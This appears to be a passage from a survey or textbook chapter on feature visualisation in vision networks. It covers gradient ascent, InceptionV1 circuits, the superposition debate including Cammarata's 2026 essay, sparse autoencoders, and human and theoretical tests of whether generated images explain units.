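Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose meaning is known, such as the output unit for a particular class. Correlation with the unit's activation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81 and recall 0.67, on a scale where 1 means that every correct description outscored every wrong one. They suggest that correlation did better because IoU reduces each activation to on or off, and no single threshold suits every unit.

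Descriptions that are too general usually come from looking only at images that activate the unit. To avoid this, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests adding contrasting examples to the images that a vision-language model uses to write the label. In the example above, a picture of a bear that did not activate the unit would be enough to rule out "animal".

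## Feature visualisation in InceptionV1: generating the image a unit responds to most

Network dissection and the labelling methods that followed it can describe a unit only with images and words collected beforehand. Generating an image by optimisation avoids this limit because the search covers all possible images. Researchers used this method to study a single network, InceptionV1, in unusual detail. They also found units that seemed to respond to unrelated things, which many in the field took as a sign that networks store concepts in a tangled way. In October 2026, one of the original researchers argued that they had misread the evidence.

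### Climbing to a stronger activation

Erhan and colleagues posed the problem in 2009. Let a(x) be the activation of the chosen unit for an image x, with the network's weights held fixed. The image to find is:

x* = the image x for which a(x) is largest

There is no formula for x* in a deep network, so the search starts from random noise and improves the image in small steps:

x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x

This is gradient ascent, where η is the step size and the derivative is the gradient with respect to the pixels. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) uses 1,000 steps for each image.

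For the two-weight edge filter, the loop can start with both pixels at a mid-grey of 0.5. The output, which is the left pixel minus the right, is then 0. The gradient is 1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. With η = 0.1, the first step changes the pixels to 0.6 and 0.4, and the output rises to 0.2. After five steps the pixels are 1 and 0, a white-to-black edge, which is the pattern the filter detects.

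The formula doesn't restrict pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Pixels of 1.1 and −0.1 would give a still higher output, although no image can contain them. Erhan and colleagues therefore fixed the sum of the image's squared pixel values. Simonyan and colleagues instead subtracted a penalty proportional to that sum, maximising S(x) − λ‖x‖², where S(x) is the logit of a class for image x, ‖x‖² is the sum of squares and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

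### Why the plain version gives noise

On a deep network trained on photographs, the plain loop usually produces something like television static that the unit responds to very strongly. This happens because tiny changes to many pixels add up. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose the gradient for each number has a size of only 0.001. Changing every number by 0.01 in the direction its gradient favours raises the activation by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5, and a person would barely notice the change. The favoured direction varies from pixel to pixel, so the accumulated changes look like noise.

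Adversarial attacks exploit the same weakness. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that the gradient often has large components at high frequencies, meaning patterns that alternate over a few pixels, whereas photographs consist mostly of low-frequency content. The noisy image does activate the unit strongly, as the loop was designed to ensure, but it doesn't help somebody who wants to know what the unit detects in photographs.

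Researchers have tried several ways to steer the search towards images that people can read.

**Penalties on roughness.** Total variation measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. If the differences are squared, the row 0 1 0 1 0 1 has a total variation of 5 and the row 0 0 0 1 1 1 has one of 1, although both contain the same amount of white. Subtracting the total variation from the activation discourages static. It also discourages real edges, so a heavy penalty blurs the image. Blurring the image between optimisation steps has a similar effect.

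With **random jitter, scaling and rotation**, the program shifts the image by a few pixels before each step and often resizes or rotates it slightly. A one-pixel shift turns 0 1 0 1 0 1 into 1 0 1 0 1 0, so one step strengthens a pattern that depends on exact pixel positions and the next weakens it. A broad stripe survives because a small shift barely changes it. The image has to activate the unit even when slightly shifted, resized or rotated, much as a real object would.

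**A Fourier parametrisation.** Here the program describes the image as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and adjusts the strength of each wave instead of each pixel. Take two neighbouring pixels, p and q, with gradients of 3 and −1. A plain step brightens p and darkens q. Now write them in terms of a shared brightness s and a difference d:

p = 3s + d

q = 3s − d

The gradient is 3 × (3 − 1) = 6 for s and 3 + 1 = 4 for d. Leaving out the step size, a step now changes p by 3 × 6 + 4 = 22 and q by 3 × 6 − 4 = 14. Both pixels brighten because the shared brightness is multiplied by 3, and the activation still rises. With a factor of 1, the step would go in the same direction as the plain one. *Feature Visualization*, a 2017 *Distill* article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, popularised a version that likewise gives coarse waves more weight than fine ones, roughly as photographs do.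 Unlike a penalty, this weighting doesn't change which image is the best possible one. It changes only the path of the search, but because the search stops at a local maximum, the path determines which image it produces.

**Learned image priors.** In 2016 Nguyen and colleagues searched among the outputs of a generator, the kind of network that produced the church scenes in the previous section. If G(z) is the picture it produces from the numbers z, the loop adjusts z to maximise a(G(z)). The results can look like photographs, but Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) object in *VITAL* that it is unclear how much of the picture comes from the network under study and how much from the generator. For example, if a unit responds only to whiskers, a good generator will probably still produce a whole cat.

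Each of these corrections adds an assumption about what images look like, and the more natural the result looks, the more of it comes from that assumption. The assumptions also suit photographs better than other images, and the method has mostly failed on game-playing agents.

### What to maximise

The loop can maximise any number the network computes, and different choices give quite different pictures. Maximising one channel at one position produces a single pattern in one part of the image, about as large as the receptive field. Maximising the channel's average over all positions produces copies of the pattern across the whole image, because each copy raises the average. The repetition therefore doesn't show that the unit responds to repeated patterns.

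To visualise a class, researchers maximise its logit. Many networks average the last convolutional layer over all positions before computing the logits, so class images often contain repeated patterns too. Zhu and Cangelosi's image for the ladybird class in MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, shows a cluster of ladybirds. Their images for a vision transformer were more diffuse and had no clear boundaries between objects.

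The target can also be a direction, a weighted sum of units such as 0.6A + 0.8B. Bau and colleagues found that random directions match far fewer human concepts than single units, but a deliberately chosen direction may show something that several units represent together.

Gradient ascent climbs towards one strong pattern, so a single image can hide the other patterns a unit responds to. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) sorted a unit's dataset examples into groups and started a separate search from the average of each group. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues instead generated several images at once and added a *diversity term*, which favours images that differ from one another in texture and style. The program maximises the sum of the activations minus λ times the sum of C over all pairs of images, where C measures the similarity between two images.

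For one unit in InceptionV1, the diverse images showed two kinds of animal face and the body of a car. According to the article, the reward for being different can also add things the unit does not respond to, such as stray eyes. Diverse images therefore suggest which objects to test, and photographs of each object can settle whether the unit responds to it.

### From edges to cars

InceptionV1, which the previous section called GoogLeNet, is a classifier that Google researchers built in 2014 and trained on ImageNet. It has a few initial layers followed by nine blocks, named 3a to 5b, which each run filters of several sizes in parallel. In 2020 Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits*, in which they tried to explain parts of the network by examining its weights. They use *circuit* to mean a group of units and the weights that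 connect them. They used feature visualisation to see what each unit seemed to detect, which let them interpret the weights between units.

Their best-supported case is a family of curve detectors in block 3b. Each unit responds to curves at a particular orientation, and together the units cover the full circle. Besides generating images, the researchers looked at photographs that activated the units and measured the units' responses to artificial curves drawn at many angles. The weights also fitted the interpretation. Edge detectors in the first layers feed detectors of lines and small curves, and a curve detector adds up the responses of those that lie along its own arc and subtracts the responses of those that cross it. In a follow-up, the researchers set the weights of such a circuit by hand, and the artificial units responded much like the trained ones. This is much stronger evidence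 that they understood the mechanism than a picture of what a unit responds to, because they could hardly have rebuilt the mechanism if they had misunderstood it.

In later layers, curve detectors help to form detectors of more complicated shapes, and after several more blocks there are units that detect parts of objects. The circuit for detecting dogs' heads spans four layers. One pathway detects heads that face left and another detects heads that face right, and the two inhibit each other. A later unit takes input from both and responds to heads facing either way.

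A car detector in block 4c shows how a circuit uses position. The main inputs from the block below are units for windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows raise the car unit's activation when they are in the upper part of its filter and lower it when they are in the lower part, and for wheels it is the other way round. With the weights simplified to 1 and −1, and the body left out:

car = ReLU(windows above − windows below + wheels below − wheels above)

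An upright car gives 1 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 2. An upside-down car gives 0 − 1 + 0 − 1 = −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. We can therefore predict from the weights that the unit will respond poorly to upside-down cars, and test this by turning photographs upside down. The prediction would follow less directly from a generated image of a car.

These circuits cover a small part of the network. The method also depends on the units at each step having a meaning that a person can name, and many units in the later blocks of InceptionV1 did not seem to have one.

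### Cat faces and car fronts

The best-known polysemantic unit is number 55 in block 4e, whose diverse images showed animal faces and a car. *Zoom In* describes it as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs", and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* brought that description to a wider public. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* mentions another polysemantic unit, in a vision model, that responds to poetry and dice.

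Polysemantic units are a problem for the circuits approach. If a unit that responds to both cats and cars has a large weight to a later unit, the later unit could be detecting either one. With dozens of such units in a layer, the weights become very hard to interpret.

*Zoom In* also describes a circuit that seemed to explain how polysemantic units arise. A unit in block 4c responds mainly to cars. In the next block, its output goes to several units that otherwise seemed to detect dogs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues inferred that the network stored "car" as a combination of dog units to save space, and they called this *superposition*.

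For example, suppose a layer has four units, A, B, C and D, and has to represent six things. Four units form six different pairs, so each thing can have its own pair, and each unit then responds to three things. A cat activates A and B, a car activates A and C, and so on. A later unit can detect cats by computing ReLU(A + B − 1), which gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for a cat and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for a car, even though the car also activates A.

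The scheme fails when two things appear together. If the first activates A and B and the second activates C and D, all four units are active and all six detectors output 1. So superposition is worthwhile only when the things are sparse, meaning they are rarely present at the same time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough to work out the whole arrangement, and showed that these networks store extra sparse features this way.

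A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Rotating AlexNet's units in the previous section made them much harder to name, although the layer stored no extra concepts. Superposition requires a layer to represent more features than it has units, and finding units with mixed responses isn't enough to show that this happens in a real network. In a 2022 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series about interpretability, Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they knew of no earlier work that had demonstrated it unambiguously.

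### Cammarata's re-reading

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, later moved to the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, presented as a working hypothesis, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. It argues that the late layers were hard to read because faults in the architecture kept them from learning well, and that weak visualisation tools made them look worse than they were.

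The main evidence comes from retraining the network. When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable units in its last layer. Cammarata trained a version with ordinary architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping the model size and training data the same, and 99% to 100% of the last layer's units were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly interpretable at every size. One unit in a smaller network covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate units for specific kinds. If unrelated things shared a unit because the network lacked room, the small networks should have had the most mixed units.

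Cammarata also re-examined the circuit in which the car detector feeds dog units. If the network had stored "car" in a combination of dog units, some later unit would have to recover it from that combination, as ReLU(A + B − 1) does in the example. Cammarata reports that no unit does this, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, says that experiments tracing gradients and switching off connections led to a different interpretation. In this interpretation, the supposed dog units detect symmetrical things that face the viewer, such as the front of a car or a dog's face, and their output goes to both the car and dog circuits.

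高 describes the cat-and-car unit as responding to V shapes, including a fox's pointed face, the front of a car, a burst of flame and the spray from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels lower its output. ImageNet has so many pictures of dogs and cats that, in the older generated images, gradient ascent could add whiskers and fur to raise the activation a little further. Viewers mistook these details for what the unit mainly responds to. Cammarata's team constrained the search to follow the activations that real images produce, and also looked for the images that make the unit's output most negative.

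The negative images help in choosing between two descriptions, but they are less informative about the network than the positive ones. InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to each unit, so a ball that gives this unit a value of −8 before the ReLU and a lawn that gives it −0.1 both produce an activation of 0. Later layers therefore receive the same input from this unit in both cases.

"V shape" is also a much broader label than "cat face", and a broad enough label will fit almost any set of images. The tests of unit descriptions in the previous section suggest drawing V shapes that belong to neither animals nor cars, at several angles and sizes, and checking whether the unit responds to most of them. The fox and the fireboat give the label some support, but examples of activating images cannot reveal that a label is too general. The new reading of the dog units is just as easy to test, since it implies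 that an owl facing the camera should activate them and a dog in profile should not.

For the mixed responses that remain, Cammarata proposes *recursive generalisation*, in which a unit develops new responses from its existing ones. In a language model, one unit that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself", which contains no "iy". These responses look unrelated to anyone who sees them only at the end of training. When Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 and followed the units that were hardest to interpret, they were also developing responses similar to the ones they already had. Nearly any two things can be joined by a chain of small steps, so to support this explanation researchers have to observe the chain during training rather than construct it afterwards.

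In another experiment, Cammarata reportedly cut block 3b, which the signal cannot bypass, from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All 10 units were still interpretable, and one "curves and rings" unit had replaced ten separate curve detectors. This is evidence against the idea that a layer with too few units always mixes features arbitrarily. It is a weaker test of superposition as Elhage and colleagues describe it, because they predict superposition only for sparse features, and almost every photograph contains many curves. A late layer, whose features are rarer, would have been a harder test of Cammarata's view.

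### The replies

The essay drew excitement and some sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a digest of coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, gives three of the critical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of units matter.

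Most of the later argument has been about language models, where Cammarata estimates that about 90% of units have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's companion paper, presents units in these models as sparse and predictable. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts such results rest on, since an explanation matters most when a model receives unusual input. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many units 23 models need for each piece of text to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. An explanation involving that many units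 is hard to follow, even if each one is easy to name.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study of language models, is directly relevant to the cat-and-car unit because it examines what a unit adds to the output as well as what activates it. One unit looks polysemantic because it responds both to questions about a password-cracking program and to questions about the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it promotes the word "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). Feature visualisation shows only what activates a unit, so it would have shown two unrelated subjects but not the word that connects them. In the cases sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once only about 1% of the time or less.

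None of these measurements concerns a vision network. Cammarata's claims about InceptionV1 rest on Cammarata's own retrained models and judgement of what is easy to interpret. Scores like those used in network dissection would strengthen the claims. Even so, the retraining result is hard to reconcile with the view that late layers must be hard to interpret, and the two examples that did most to establish superposition in vision now have plausible alternative explanations.

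### The case for sparse autoencoders

If networks do use superposition, the units are the wrong things to visualise, and one first has to recover the features stored in combinations of them. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to copy a layer's activations by way of a longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any one input. With a as the layer's activations, f as the longer list and â as the copy:

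f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ × (the sum of f), so the copy has to be accurate while few entries of f are active. For the layer with four units and six things, a sparse autoencoder with six entries could learn one entry for each pair of units, and each entry would then respond to a single thing. Researchers can visualise an entry by gradient ascent, just as they would a unit.

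Sparse autoencoders have had some success on InceptionV1. They found additional curve detectors at orientations between those of the known units, and they split some polysemantic units into parts that each had a clearer meaning. The new curve detectors are harder to interpret than they first appear, because orientation is continuous and a curve halfway between two detectors activates both somewhat. A longer list of detectors can always divide a continuous range more finely, whether or not later layers use the finer division. Splitting a polysemantic unit is better evidence, although Cammarata would say that the parts had a common theme nobody had spotted.

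Cammarata's wider objection is that a sparse autoencoder approximates the network, and people end up studying the approximation instead. According to 高, the essay also reports that the extracted features responded several times more broadly than the original units, although sparse autoencoders are meant to find features that respond more narrowly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found, again in language models, that ordinary units are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders.

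*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) separates a unit's meanings without training a second network. It identifies which lower units are responsible for the activation on each image. If cat images activate a unit through one set of lower units and car images through another, the method treats the unit as two "virtual" ones. This could help to decide whether unit 55 detects V-shapes or holds two unrelated concepts, since a V-shape detector should get its activation from much the same lower units for cats and cars.

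### Images for newer networks

Much of the dispute is about whether the pictures were any good, and the standard method has produced worse ones on newer networks. Görgün and colleagues found that both the Fourier method and MACO, a 2023 refinement, gave repetitive and hardly recognisable images on large residual networks and vision transformers. MACO fixes the strength of each wave at its value in a typical photograph and lets the optimisation change only the waves' positions.

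VITAL replaces activation maximisation with a search for an image whose activations in the earlier layers have a similar spread of values to those of real images. For a class, the real images are random photographs of that class, and for a unit inside the network they are the patches that activate it most. Within each channel, the method sorts both sets of activations and matches them by rank, so the largest generated value gets the largest real value as its target. Suppose the generated image gives 3, 0, 9 and 1 at four positions, and the real image gives 2, 4, 0 and 1. The targets are then 2, 0, 4 and 1. The average squared difference is (1 + 0 + 25 + 0) / 4 = 6.5, and nearly all of it comes from the 9. Gradient descent therefore pulls the 9 down towards 4, whereas activation maximisation would push it higher. The method also discourages repetition, because an image full of repeated eyes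 has too many high values in the eye channel.

Matching real images shares a weakness with dataset examples. If the patches that activate an ear detector all show grass behind the animal, the method will reproduce the grass. Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score, which estimates how much it contributed to the target unit. They use layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes the unit's activation back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. A grass channel with an activation of 8 and a relevance of 0 then has a value of 0. This makes the image only as trustworthy as the attribution. Görgün and colleagues also tried using guided backpropagation, whose maps had looked the same on randomised networks, to calculate relevance.

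Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with the Fourier method, MACO and DeepInversion, which reconstructs typical images of a class, on five networks trained on ImageNet: a ResNet-50, a DenseNet, a ConvNeXt and two vision transformers. They measured whether classifiers assigned the generated images to the right class and how closely the images statistically resembled real ones, and they ran a study with human participants. They report that VITAL improved on the earlier methods in both the scores and the human study. VITAL takes about 40 seconds to generate an image for a class, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO. For a unit inside the network, VITAL takes two to three minutes.

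Resemblance to real images is a lenient test for a method that uses real images as its target. It also favours pictures that look right over pictures that reveal something unexpected, such as a unit that responds to an object's usual background. All the methods had trouble with complex spatial arrangements, in VITAL's case partly because sorting the activations discards their positions. The human study comes closer to the purpose of feature visualisation, but people can find an image understandable without being able to predict from it when the unit will be active.

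## Tests of whether generated images explain a unit

If a generated image explains a unit, people who have seen it should be better at predicting when the unit will be active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses this idea to define the utility of an explanation:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

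Researchers had been generating images for over a decade before anyone measured how well the images explain units inside a network. The first results showed that the images help explain these units, but ordinary photographs often help more.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, asked people to pick which of two new photographs strongly activates a channel of InceptionV1. The other photograph activates it very little. To help them choose, the researchers showed them reference images for the channel's strongest and weakest activations. These were either photographs or images made by optimisation with the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

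In the first experiment, ten participants were right 82% of the time with generated images and 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they were right about 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. The utility was therefore roughly 0.32 for generated images and 0.42 for photographs. Participants were also more confident with photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster.

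A second experiment, with 23 participants, confirmed the advantage of photographs. People who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, as in many publications, accuracy fell to 65% with a generated image and 73% with a photograph. To check whether their choice of channels had put generated images at a disadvantage, Borowski and colleagues compared random channels with channels hand-picked for being easy to interpret, and found no significant difference.

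Generated images contain some information about a unit, but these percentages are close to the best one could expect, because the researchers took the test photographs from the two extremes of activation. The task may also favour photographs as references. If the reference photographs all show beaches, a participant can correctly choose a test photograph of a beach without knowing whether the unit responds to sand, water or the horizon.

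### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

In 2017, Olah and colleagues claimed a more specific advantage for feature visualisation, writing that optimisation "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations".

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim with an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch 90 pixels wide. They placed one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose which copy activated the unit more. For example, someone who has learned that a unit responds to eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are still visible.

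The researchers collected answers from 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk for each type of reference image. Participants were right 60% of the time with no reference images and about 67% of the time with generated images, a utility of only 0.07. Accuracy was almost the same with photographs, and with a mixture of photographs and generated images. Simply choosing the copy in which the main object is least covered, which requires no reference images, gave the right answer 63% of the time.

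These results don't support the claim that generated images are especially good at showing causes. They are less useful for ranking the types of image, because something about the task seems to have limited everyone's accuracy. In one condition, the reference photographs were blurred except for the patch that mattered most to the unit, which should have been a strong hint, yet accuracy was still about 67%. The two first authors took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the other participants. A square of fixed size often can't cover exactly the part a unit responds to, and people tended to do better when the two patches differed more in their effect on the activation. Accuracy also varied greatly between units. It was high for a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but close to chance or only slightly above it for most.

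### Larger and newer networks

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the task of choosing between two photographs to test whether larger networks are easier to interpret. One might expect them to be, since they have more units and less need to store several features in each. They compared nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million weights to a ConvNeXt with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. The experiment covered 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses.

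With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than InceptionV1, which was almost ten years old. Generated images were less helpful than photographs in every network where the researchers tested both. InceptionV1 had an advantage with generated images because researchers had developed the method mainly on that network, but this can't explain the results with photographs.

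Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task slightly harder for two of the networks by replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. These are still strong responses, since only about 500 photographs in a collection of 50,000 activate a unit more strongly. Accuracy with photographs fell sharply, and accuracy with generated images fell almost to chance. This is a more serious problem for generated images than their lower score on the easy task, because a generated image is of little use if it helps people predict only what activates a unit most strongly.

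Experiments on this scale are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It compares each test photograph with the reference photographs, using a model of how similar images look to people, and chooses the better match. For individual units, its scores correlated with the human scores at 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 expected given the noise in the human data. The researchers also used the program to predict which untested units would be easy or hard, and results from 236 new participants confirmed the predictions. They then applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 scored highest, and more accurate networks tended to score lower.

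The program's success also reveals a weakness of the task. The program has no information about the unit and only measures how similar the pictures look, so a person who scores well may also be relying only on visual similarity.

The link between accuracy and interpretability depends on the measure of interpretability. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* uses other computed scores, such as how clear a unit's dataset examples are, and finds that smaller and less accurate convolutional networks are usually harder to interpret.

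In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found another flaw in the task. They replaced the strongly activating reference photographs with ones from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about what activates the unit. Participants still did better than guessing, with 60.0% correct for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could use the weakly activating references to rule out the wrong answer. The ResNet-50 had scored higher in the 2023 experiment, at 83% compared with 80% for the transformer, but its gain over the new baseline is smaller, at 23 points compared with about 26.

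Colin and colleagues therefore designed a task with no wrong answer to rule out. Participants saw a generated image, nine photographs and heat maps of where a feature was active, then clicked where they expected it to be active in a new photograph. The features were entries of sparse autoencoders rather than single units. Scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86, where chance is 50. A network trained on labelled images scored highest, above four newer foundation models of similar size that were trained on broader tasks.

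In a related task, participants described each feature in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about features from DINOv2, one of the foundation models, although it had the lowest score on the clicking task. Feeling that one understands a feature is therefore poor evidence of understanding it. The experiment can't show how much the generated images contributed, because all participants saw them together with the photographs and heat maps.

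### Does the network process the images alike?

A generated image might also activate a unit by a different route through the network than photographs do. It would then be a poor guide to how the network handles photographs, however well viewers understood it. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a test for this in *Don't trust your eyes*, partly inspired by the randomisation tests for heat maps.

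They used the output units of InceptionV1, because each of these is known to stand for one class. If a generated image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate much the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. The researchers randomly chose ten classes and generated ten images for each. In every layer, they computed the rank correlation between the activations produced by different images, and averaged it over three kinds of pair:

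- *s*, for two photographs of the same class, such as two cats. This is the upper reference point, the most similarity one could hope for.
- *d*, for two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane. This is the lower reference point, the similarity between unrelated images.
- *v*, for a generated image and a photograph of the same class.

They put the results on a common scale:

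score = (v − d) / (s − d)

A score of 1 means the network processes the generated image as it would another photograph of the class, and 0 means the generated image is no more similar than a photograph of something else. If *s* is 0.5, *d* is 0.2 and *v* is 0.23 in some layer, the score is 0.03 / 0.3 = 0.1.

The score was close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network's layers. In these layers, a generated cat produced activations about as different from those of real cats as a photograph of a pizza would. The score rose only in the last third, as expected near the output that the image was optimised to activate. Other measures of similarity gave the same result.

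Geirhos and colleagues accept that generated images may differ from photographs in simple properties such as texture, so a low score in the first few layers would be harmless. But the score was also low in middle layers that Olah and colleagues had described as responding to parts of objects. To check whether unfamiliar images always score badly, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other collections, one of which contains only things outside the ImageNet classes. Photographs of the same kind of thing still produced much more similar activations than generated images did. An ordinary change of dataset can't explain the result, although generated images may be much further from the training data than either collection.

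The test may be too strict. Photographs of a class often share a background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes, which raises the upper reference point. If the aeroplane unit doesn't need the sky, a good generated image should leave it out, but would score lower for doing so. The test can also be too lenient. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs all show cows on grass. A generated image of a cow on grass would pass, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit. They tested only output units, so it is unclear how well images of units inside the network would do.

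*Feature Accentuation* (2024) confirms that conventional generated images do badly on a similar comparison. Its method instead alters a photograph to bring out what a unit responds to. Keeping the altered image very close to the original gave excellent scores in the early layers but worse ones in the later layers, so a network does not necessarily process a natural-looking image like a natural one in every layer.

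### What a maximum reveals about a function

Better optimisation might produce images that pass this test, but Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that applies however good the images are. A unit is a function *f* that turns an image *x* into an activation. A perfect visualisation finds the image with the highest activation, and can also find the image with the lowest to show what suppresses the unit. The theorem concerns how well someone can predict *f*(x) for a new image, given both of these images and their activations.

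Take an "image" of one pixel, with a brightness between 0 and 1, and two possible units:

f₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2x)

Both units have their lowest activation, 0, at x = 0 and their highest, 1, at x = 1, so their visualisations can be identical. Yet at x = 0.5 the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1. (Each function is flat over half its range, but a very slight slope there would make the extremes unique without removing the problem.) Anyone who predicts the activation at x = 0.5 from the visualisation alone must give the same answer for both units, and so will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

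The general result has the same form. For any unit *f* and any rule for making predictions from its visualisation, there is another unit *g* with the same visualisation for which:

largest error of the rule on g ≥ (g_max − g_min) / 2

Always guessing the midpoint between a unit's lowest and highest activations gives an error of at most half the range. Without further knowledge of the unit, no way of reading the generated images can guarantee a smaller error than this guess, which ignores them. No method can even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

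Geirhos and colleagues worked out which additional assumptions about the unit would help:

| What one knows about the unit | Can one predict its activation? | Can one tell whether it is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No |
| It is made up of linear pieces | No | No |
| It never falls as any input rises, or never rises | No | No |
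| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | No | No |
| Its slope never exceeds a known limit | No | Only if the limit is small |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that a prediction is not guaranteed to be right in general, though it may be right in a particular case. The weighted sum is the most surprising entry. With two pixels, the functions x₁ and 1 − x₂ both have a minimum of 0 at (0, 1) and a maximum of 1 at (1, 0), but at (1, 1) the first is 1 and the second is 0.

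Treating a unit as a black box means assuming nothing about how its activation depends on the pixels, including anything that would help predict its activation. Studying the network enough to justify such an assumption would mean that it was no longer a black box. The two assumptions that guarantee a full prediction are also false for a unit that responds to thousands of pixels in a complicated way. A limit on the slope is more realistic, but adversarial attacks show that ordinary networks can have very steep slopes. Training a network to resist such attacks tends to make its slopes gentler. In the 2023 experiment, people did significantly better with generated images from a ResNet-50 trained this way than with those from an ordinary one, although photographs still helped them more. The improvement fits the theory.

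The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't contradict the 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured. Training may tend to produce units that people can predict reasonably well from the images that activate them most. Geirhos and colleagues leave this question open, and point out that a person can't tell from the image whether a unit is one of the predictable ones. The argument also applies to dataset examples, since two units can share their most activating photographs and respond differently to the rest.

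Someone with access to a network can deliberately alter it so that its visualisations are misleading but its accuracy barely changes.

### Images as sources of hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualisation can reply that they never meant the images to be complete explanations. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the method on its own "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and recommended combining it with other tools. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise researchers to use generated images to explore a network but not to confirm claims about it.

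This is a reasonable defence, and it fits the work on curve detectors, where other experiments supported what the generated images suggested. It doesn't justify a label such as "dog-head detector" when the only evidence is a generated image. It also leaves open whether generated images are a better source of hypotheses than photographs, which are easier to obtain and were at least as helpful in the prediction experiments. None of those experiments measured how often a generated image led a researcher to a correct idea that photographs had not suggested.

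A hypothesis based on a generated image needs to predict the unit's activation on images not used to form it, including images that should leave the unit inactive. Suppose the generated image shows orange fur with black stripes. The unit might respond to stripes, to orange fur or only to the two together. Photographs of zebras, striped shirts and ginger cats would help distinguish these possibilities. The test set should include images that activate the unit moderately as well as those that activate it most strongly. The researcher can then edit the stripes out of a photograph of a tiger and compare the effect on the unit's activation with that of an equally large edit elsewhere in the picture.

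Even if every prediction is right, the researcher still needs an ablation to show that the network uses the unit to recognise tigers.

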